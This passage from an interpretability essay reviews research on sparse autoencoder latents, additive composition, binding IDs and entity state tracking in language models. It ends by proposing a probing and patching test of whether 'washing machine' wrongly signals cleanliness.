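In the other check, Bolik and colleagues examined how latents became inactive by looking at each latent's value before the SAE applied its cut-off, which sets low values to zero. A clearly negative value would suggest that the vector points away from the latent's direction, while a value near zero would suggest that the direction is absent. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun. Llama and most of the other Gemma SAEs showed a similar pattern. In Mistral, almost all were negative, and GPT-2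 fitted neither pattern.

Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that most of the models remove latents rather than suppress them. But cancellation can also leave a value near zero. In the washing example, a layer that corrects "washing" adds −2u to 2u, which gives exactly zero. "Near zero" also includes values just below the cut-off, so some of these latents may hardly have changed.

### Interference between directions

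A latent could disappear even though the model's representation of the shovel is intact. One possible cause is interference from superposition. Suppose the direction for "yellow" has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the direction of one of the shovel's latents. Adding "yellow" at a strength of 5 then lowers that latent's value by 0.5, which may be enough to switch it off.

To see how much interference could explain, Bolik and colleagues took the vector for a bare noun, added up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions, each with a random strength, and scaled the sum to the original vector's length. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, adding directions with positive strengths caused losses as large as those from real adjectives. But the simulated losses didn't grow with depth as the real ones did. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the simulation caused high losses whether the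 strengths were positive, negative or mixed. If interference were the main cause, these models should also have lost far more latents than Gemma with real adjectives, but they didn't.

Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but can't be the whole explanation. This seems right, especially as the simulation probably exaggerates interference. It added 2,000 directions, while the densest Gemma SAEs are meant to have 60 to 150 latents active at a time, so adding a single adjective should be a much smaller disturbance. The simulation's main weakness is that it used random directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that interference helps instead of adding noise, and random directions can't reproduce this.

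### Absorption by more specific latents

The fault could also come from how SAEs divide information among latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". This latent was active for most words beginning with S but not for "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly.

The SAE had another latent for "short", whose direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The vector therefore did contain the first-letter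 information, as part of the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it happens because one latent can represent two features. Grindrod's example of a latent for women's names that leaves out "Lily" is another case. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. Bolik and colleagues' toy model had only independent features, so its good results don't show that an SAE would pass the test when features are related.

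"Yellow shovel" implies "shovel", just as "short" implies "starts with S". If an SAE had a latent for yellow shovels, it could keep the general shovel latent from activating. An SAE is unlikely to have a latent for such a rare phrase, although one for something like "brightly coloured tool" might have the same effect. "Washing machine" is much more likely to have its own latent, so the "machine" latent could fail to activate on that phrase even though the model still represents a washing machine as a machine.

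Bolik and colleagues' argument against absorption relies on a type of SAE designed to prevent it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train such SAEs with nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Training therefore penalizes gaps in a general latent among the first 2,048, because the smallest dictionary can't use later, more specific latents to fill them. In Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an SAE without the nesting.

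Bolik and colleagues used SAEs of this nested type for Gemma 3. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should lose noticeably fewer latents than the others, but they lost about as many. This is only indirect evidence, because all the nested SAEs were trained on Gemma and all the others on different models. Gemma might lose more latents than Llama for some unrelated reason, which would hide the benefit of nesting. Bussmann and colleagues compared nested and ordinary SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order. Repeating the shovel test on those SAEs would give much stronger evidence.

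### Rewriting by the model

The remaining possibility is that the model itself changes its representation of the noun. Bolik and colleagues favour something like this, at least for deeper layers, where they suggest the model moves towards a different internal concept of the more specific phrase. Losses that grow with depth fit this view, since later layers have had more opportunity to add information from the adjective. The finding that many lost latents were active at the noun in earlier layers also fits.

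But nobody has tested this explanation directly. Its main support is that interference and absorption seem insufficient, and the case against absorption is weak. Bolik and colleagues didn't change any activations to see whether the model's output depended on the lost latents. They had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and then predict from the descriptions where each would be active. The predictions were slightly less accurate for lost latents than for surviving ones, which might mean that the lost ones depend more on context. The difference was mostly within the error bars, and Bolik and colleagues treat it as weak evidence.

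Even if the model rewrites the noun, the change may not involve its meaning. Some latents active at a word relate to its grammar or to what is likely to come next, as Grindrod's examples from *Moby-Dick* show. A probe trained to detect tools could help distinguish absorption from rewriting. If it still detected a tool in "yellow shovel" after the "tool" latent stopped being active, absorption would be the better explanation for that latent. If the probe's score also fell, that would support rewriting.

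### What lost latents mean for collisions

Whatever the cause, "shovel" can lose half its latents in "yellow shovel" without changing its meaning, so lost latents alone are not evidence that a word has changed sense. If a researcher found that 40% of the latents for "machine" disappeared in "washing machine", they would still need to show that the loss was greater than with ordinary adjectives, or that the lost latents were the ones that represent the relevant meaning. Surviving latents alone don't show that a word has kept its sense either, because sense-blind latents can survive a real change of sense.

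Overlap between sets of latents is a poor guide to meaning in other ways as well. Bolik and colleagues used it to predict how typical people consider something to be of its category, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the latents for "bird" and those for each species was essentially unrelated to people's ratings. (The similarity of the dense vectors did no better.)

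Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that latent activations also change when the request stays the same. They took 1,000 prompts and made small edits to the wording or punctuation, added irrelevant context, or placed the request in a different format. They compared latent activations at the same token in 27 SAEs from eight models. In all 27, changes to the context or format had larger consistent effects than small edits.

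These effects were systematic. Mei and Ma selected latents that changed in a consistent direction on some versions of a prompt, then tested them on new versions. The latents changed in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool. The changes also caused linear classifiers for unsafe requests to sometimes give the wrong answer. A probe for "clean" could similarly respond to the format of a prompt as well as to the state of the machine. Mei and Ma measured how strongly latents changed, not how many disappeared, so their figures aren't comparable with the lost-latent rate.

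### Do the effects of latents add up?

Latents can also combine in their effect on the model's behaviour. If removing either of two latents lowers the probability of an answer, removing both might lower it by the sum of the two drops, but it might not, because later layers are nonlinear.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six behaviours:

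- copying a name
- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing a gendered pronoun
- recalling a fact
- identifying the indirect object of a sentence
- comparing two numbers

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and removed different combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They tried 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations, using 256 to estimate the effect of each latent and the other 128 to test the predictions.

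The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum of separate effects doesn't explain. A residual of 0 means the effects add up perfectly. The median residual for each model and behaviour ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so addition explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variation. Addition also ranked the combinations well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. Including a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996.

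These are good results for addition, but a small residual can hide a large interaction. Suppose the model's score for an answer is 0 without latents A and B, 1 with either of them, and 3 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 2 instead of 3, yet the residual is only about 0.05, because the best-fitting sum spreads the error over all four cases. Even if the score changed only when both latents were present, the residual would be just a third. With 16 latents, one important interaction could easily be missed among the effects of the others.

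The SAE's latents are, on the whole, better units for addition than arbitrary directions. Ma and colleagues tested this by describing the same part of the activation with 16 randomly rotated directions instead of the latents. The residual was higher with the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the latents. In a few cases the difference was tiny, as for comparing numbers in Mistral (0.066 with the rotated directions and 0.065 with the latents).

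This is consistent with the shovel test, because Ma and colleagues chose latents that were already active in a particular prompt, after the earlier layers had processed the context. Adding "yellow" can change which latents are active at "shovel", and the effects of those that remain can still be additive. In "dirty washing machine", the model might first have to keep a "cleaned" latent inactive. Addition could then describe the remaining latents well, but it wouldn't explain why "cleaned" was not among them.

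Predictions were usually worse in earlier layers. The table gives the median residual at the earliest and latest layers compared.

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.27 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Indirect object | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

This is probably partly because a late layer has fewer layers after it, which leaves less computation to make the effects interact. The residual for the randomly rotated directions also fell in eight of the nine comparisons, so the improvement isn't only due to better latents in later layers.

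Addition failed most clearly when Ma and colleagues steered a model by adding directions instead of removing active latents. They took 16 directions from earlier work, each meant to improve Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions. The residual was 0.64, so the separate effects explained about a third of the variation in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.59. Including the effects of pairs lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised the rank correlation to 0.78.

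The results varied greatly by subject, with a residual of 0.22 for engineering but 0.92 for chemistry and 0.91 for physics. For law, including pairs made the predictions worse, raising the residual from 0.77 to 0.93. The 16 directions also went into different layers, so the later ones acted on activations that the earlier ones had already changed. Measuring accuracy may also have made addition look worse. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so two directions that are each too weak to change an answer might still change it together.

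## State changes and a direct test of the washing-machine case

A model can treat "washing" in "washing machine" as a purpose and still misinterpret "She moved the shirt and washed the dirty washing machine." It might conclude that the shirt was washed, or correctly identify the machine as the thing washed but fail to infer that it is now clean. So the model also has to bind each property and action to the right object, and then update that object's state.

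### Labels that bind words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". They propose that the model marks each pair with a shared label, called a binding ID, by adding a vector to the representation of each word. For pair number k:

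vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The label vectors b(k) and c(k) depend on the pair's number but not on which name or country it contains. The model answers the question by matching Bob's label to a country's label.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels of the two pairs by averaging over many texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They used this difference to swap the labels of the two countries in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the labels of the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

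The labels also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task. Labels from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%, and one question-answering format involved a different mechanism.

Binding IDs are an example of the matching tags that could solve the dirty dishes problem by linking "dirty" to the machine and not to the dishes. But the IDs contain no information about cleanliness, so they can neither cause nor correct the washing-machine error.

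Labels based on order become unreliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that in lists of 20 groups, position explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour for groups in the middle. All nine models studied also used words in the question to find the words grouped with them, or used a direct pointer to the answer. A test of the washing-machine case should therefore mention only one or two objects, because with more, a failure to bind could be mistaken for a collision.

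### Reading facts from activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds on binding IDs to read whole facts, such as that Greg is a nurse, from a model's activations. Linear probes first check every token for names, countries, occupations and foods. The method then matches each country, occupation or food with the name whose vector is most similar within a 50-dimensional part of the activation. To find this part, the researchers erased the binding information and calculated which small changes would restore the right answers.

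The probes were trained only on simple templates, but they also worked on short stories and, less reliably, on Spanish translations. When the prompt began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, the model's answers got worse while the probes stayed accurate. Feng and colleagues warn that these results don't guarantee that the probes will be accurate in other settings.

One could build a similar probe to detect that a machine is dirty. But nothing changes state in the texts Feng and colleagues used, and they leave state changes to future work. After someone washes the dirty machine, the word "dirty" is still in the text and may still have the same label as "machine", so the probe could still classify the machine as dirty.

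*Lost with a Map* (2026) shows that this is a real risk. In dialogues where a value changed partway through, probes could still read the old value where it was originally mentioned with 87–90% accuracy, and the new value where it was mentioned with 89–94% accuracy. But at the point where the model had to act, a probe predicting which value was current did little better than guessing.

### How models handle actions

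In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described the contents of seven boxes to a model, then told it to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

If models kept a running record of all the boxes, a probe at the last word should find it. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model worked through the operations in order from layer to layer. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once when it reaches the question.

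The model seems to leave out a removed object by putting a "remove tag" on the object's name in the instruction, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. When the researchers erased this tag in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the same information at the box number did not have this effect, so the tag responsible for it doesn't record which box the object came from.

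This predicts specific errors, which Tang and colleagues then found. The table shows how often each model wrongly left an object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

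Erasing the tag corrected 59–74% of the errors about hats and pills.

Washing might work in a similar way. If "washed" puts a "cleaned" tag on the word "machine", the model will be right when there is only one machine. But if there is a dirty machine in the kitchen and another in the garage, washing one could make the model treat both as clean. This error would have nothing to do with the meaning of "washing machine", which is another reason to keep the test sentences simple.

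Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about when models update. Their texts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swap the contents and ask what is in Box R. Patching the vector at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box. Patching at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all the boxes. The model seems to leave the original pairs unchanged and look up the other box's binding ID when it answers. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

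If this applies to washing, the vector at "machine" might never reflect the change, even in a model that answers correctly. But *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) suggests that models do carry some state information forward as they read. Replacing the internal states for the last few items of an object-tracking history with those from another history changed the state that the model reported.

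#### Changes that the text doesn't spell out

The box experiments also differ from the washing case in that they name every possible answer, so the model can find "sock" where it first appeared. Tang and colleagues suspect that this makes models less likely to update as they go. "She washed the dirty shirt" doesn't contain the word "clean", so the model has to infer the new state.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied a case more like this, in which an AI agent had to move files without touching locked ones. The agent received messages that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before each command, about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 23% without reasoning. Its direct answers about the locks also tended towards the outdated value.

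Flipping a lock is harder to track than washing a shirt, because the lock's new state depends on its previous one, while washing always leaves the shirt clean. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of change, and ranks overwriting a value as easier than computing a new value from the old one. None of the pretrained models it tested, including frontier models, could reliably track the harder kind over long sequences. Current models should easily be able to track a single wash.

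### A proposed test

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of "dirty washing machine". Such a test would combine different actions with different objects, in sentences such as "She washed the dirty washing machine." The table gives the correct state after each action.

| Object | She washed it | She moved it |
|---|---|---|
| dirty washing machine | clean | dirty |
| dirty sewing machine | clean | dirty |
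| dirty coffee machine | clean | dirty |
| dirty cotton shirt | clean | dirty |

The most important comparison is between the washing machine and the sewing machine when someone only moves them. "Sewing" is a good match for "washing" because it has the same grammatical form and also names a purpose, but has nothing to do with cleanliness. If "washing" contributes cleanliness, as in the numerical example, the dirty washing machine should score as cleaner on a probe than the dirty sewing machine.

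Such a difference could also arise because the model treats washing machines as cleaner by default. To check this, one could add sentences that describe the machine as clean or leave out the adjective. The default should stop mattering when the machine is described as dirty, but under additive composition the difference is the same in all three cases.

The test also needs other sentences with the same structure, such as "She sharpened the blunt pencil sharpener" and "She dried the wet hair dryer", since one phrase may have its own quirks. The pencil sharpener may be an especially difficult case, because some models split "sharpener" into pieces and one of them could be "sharp", the state being tested.

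#### Answers and probes

The researcher would first ask the model whether the object is now clean or dirty, and record how much more probable "clean" is than "dirty". The researcher should ask the question with the two options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first. The model should answer without writing out its reasoning, which would add new mentions of "clean" and "dirty" to the text. Good current models will probably get every sentence right, but the aim is to find out how they do it. Smaller models that make mistakes can show what a collision looks like in the activations.

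The next step is to train a linear probe for clean and dirty on unrelated objects, such as plates, boots and windows. If the training sentences only describe clean plates and dirty plates, the probe may learn to detect the words "clean" and "dirty", so in half of the sentences the object's final state should contradict the adjective, as in "She scrubbed the dirty plate" or "He dropped the clean boots in the mud". No sentence should contain any form of "wash".

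*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early study of this kind, compared its probes with a baseline that assumes nothing changes. In the washing-machine test, that baseline would be right half the time. The researcher should also test the probe on objects absent from its training data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) likewise estimated binding IDs from half of the entities and tested them on the rest.

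The researcher would then apply the probe at every layer and at several positions, including "machine", the full stop and the end of the question. The box studies suggest that the end of the question matters most. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) gives another reason to check several positions. It used models that can also generate images, and turned their internal vectors into pictures. After a text about a car painted bright red, the vector at a pronoun was not enough to produce a picture of the right object in the right colour, but combining it with the vector at the colour word often did.

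#### Patching the verb and the compound

Like *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the test should combine probing with patching. The researcher should patch the verb and the compound separately, starting from "She moved the dirty coffee machine":

- Copying in the vector at "washed" tests whether the verb alone can change the answer to "clean".
- Copying in the vectors at "washing" and "machine" from "She moved the dirty washing machine" should leave the answer as "dirty". If "clean" becomes more likely, the compound still carries an unwanted trace of cleaning.

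Patching "washing" and "machine" one at a time would show where the trace is. It could well be at "washing", since the literal meaning of an idiom can reach the prediction directly from the idiom's own words. Feng and Steinhardt kept the vectors at later words fixed during their swaps to measure only what the patched word stored. Running the experiment with and without this restriction would show how much of the effect passes through later words.

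#### Comparing latents

None of these steps distinguishes the rival accounts. To do that, the researcher needs to compare "washing" as an act with "washing" as a purpose in many contexts. In a model that reads from left to right, the researcher should make this comparison at the word "machine", as in "She is washing the machine" and "This is the washing machine". Both sentences contain "washing" and end with "machine".

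The main question is whether the same latents distinguish the act from the purpose in every context. If they do, replacing the purpose direction with the act direction in "She moved the dirty washing machine" should make the model answer as if someone had washed the machine.

Failing to find such latents would be weak evidence, because an SAE can miss information that the model uses. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes a toy transformer that stores facts as combinations of an entity and a relation. A linear probe identified the combinations perfectly, but the best SAE latent for each combination averaged an F1 score of only 0.195. It would therefore be wise to also look for the direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average vector for the act from the average vector for the purpose.

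#### What each account predicts

The table includes one-unit storage, in which the model retrieves a stored meaning for the whole phrase.

| Result | Context-dependent rewriting | Sense-specific features | One-unit storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that separate act from purpose | Vary with the context | The same in every context | Mostly specific to the appliance |
| Swapping in a direction learned from other uses of "washing" | Little effect | Changes the answer | Little effect |
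| "Dirty carrot-washing machine" | As good as "washing machine" | As good as "washing machine" | More errors |
| Correct answers for "dirty washing machine" | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The vector at "machine" depends on the word before it | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Cleanliness at "machine" rises in early layers, then falls | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Patching whole vectors changes the answer | Possible | Possible | Possible |

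The last four results would not distinguish between the accounts, although they are the easiest to obtain. The rare phrase helps identify one-unit storage, but it can't distinguish the other two accounts from each other.

If a direction learned from "washing line" and "washing powder" also works for "washing machine", that would be good evidence for a sense-specific feature. If a direction learned from "sewing machine" and "frying pan" works too, the model probably has a general feature for purposes.

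#### Controls

"She washed the dirty washing machine" contains two forms of "wash", and some attention heads respond to repeated words regardless of their meaning. The test should therefore also include a version with "scrubbed" in place of "washed". If an unusual result appears with "washed" but not with "scrubbed", repetition is the likely cause. The sentences with "moved" avoid this problem because they contain only one form of "wash".

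Patching requires the words in two sentences to line up, so the compounds should have the same number of tokens. This is why the table uses "cotton shirt" instead of just "shirt". If a model splits "sharpener" but not "dryer", the researcher should analyse them separately.

Ordinary adjectives also switch off many of a noun's latents, so the researcher should compare the latents that "machine" loses in "washing machine" with those it loses in "sewing machine" and "old machine". Even an unusually large loss in "washing machine" would only identify candidates, and the researcher would still have to change those latents and check whether the model's answer about the dirt changes.
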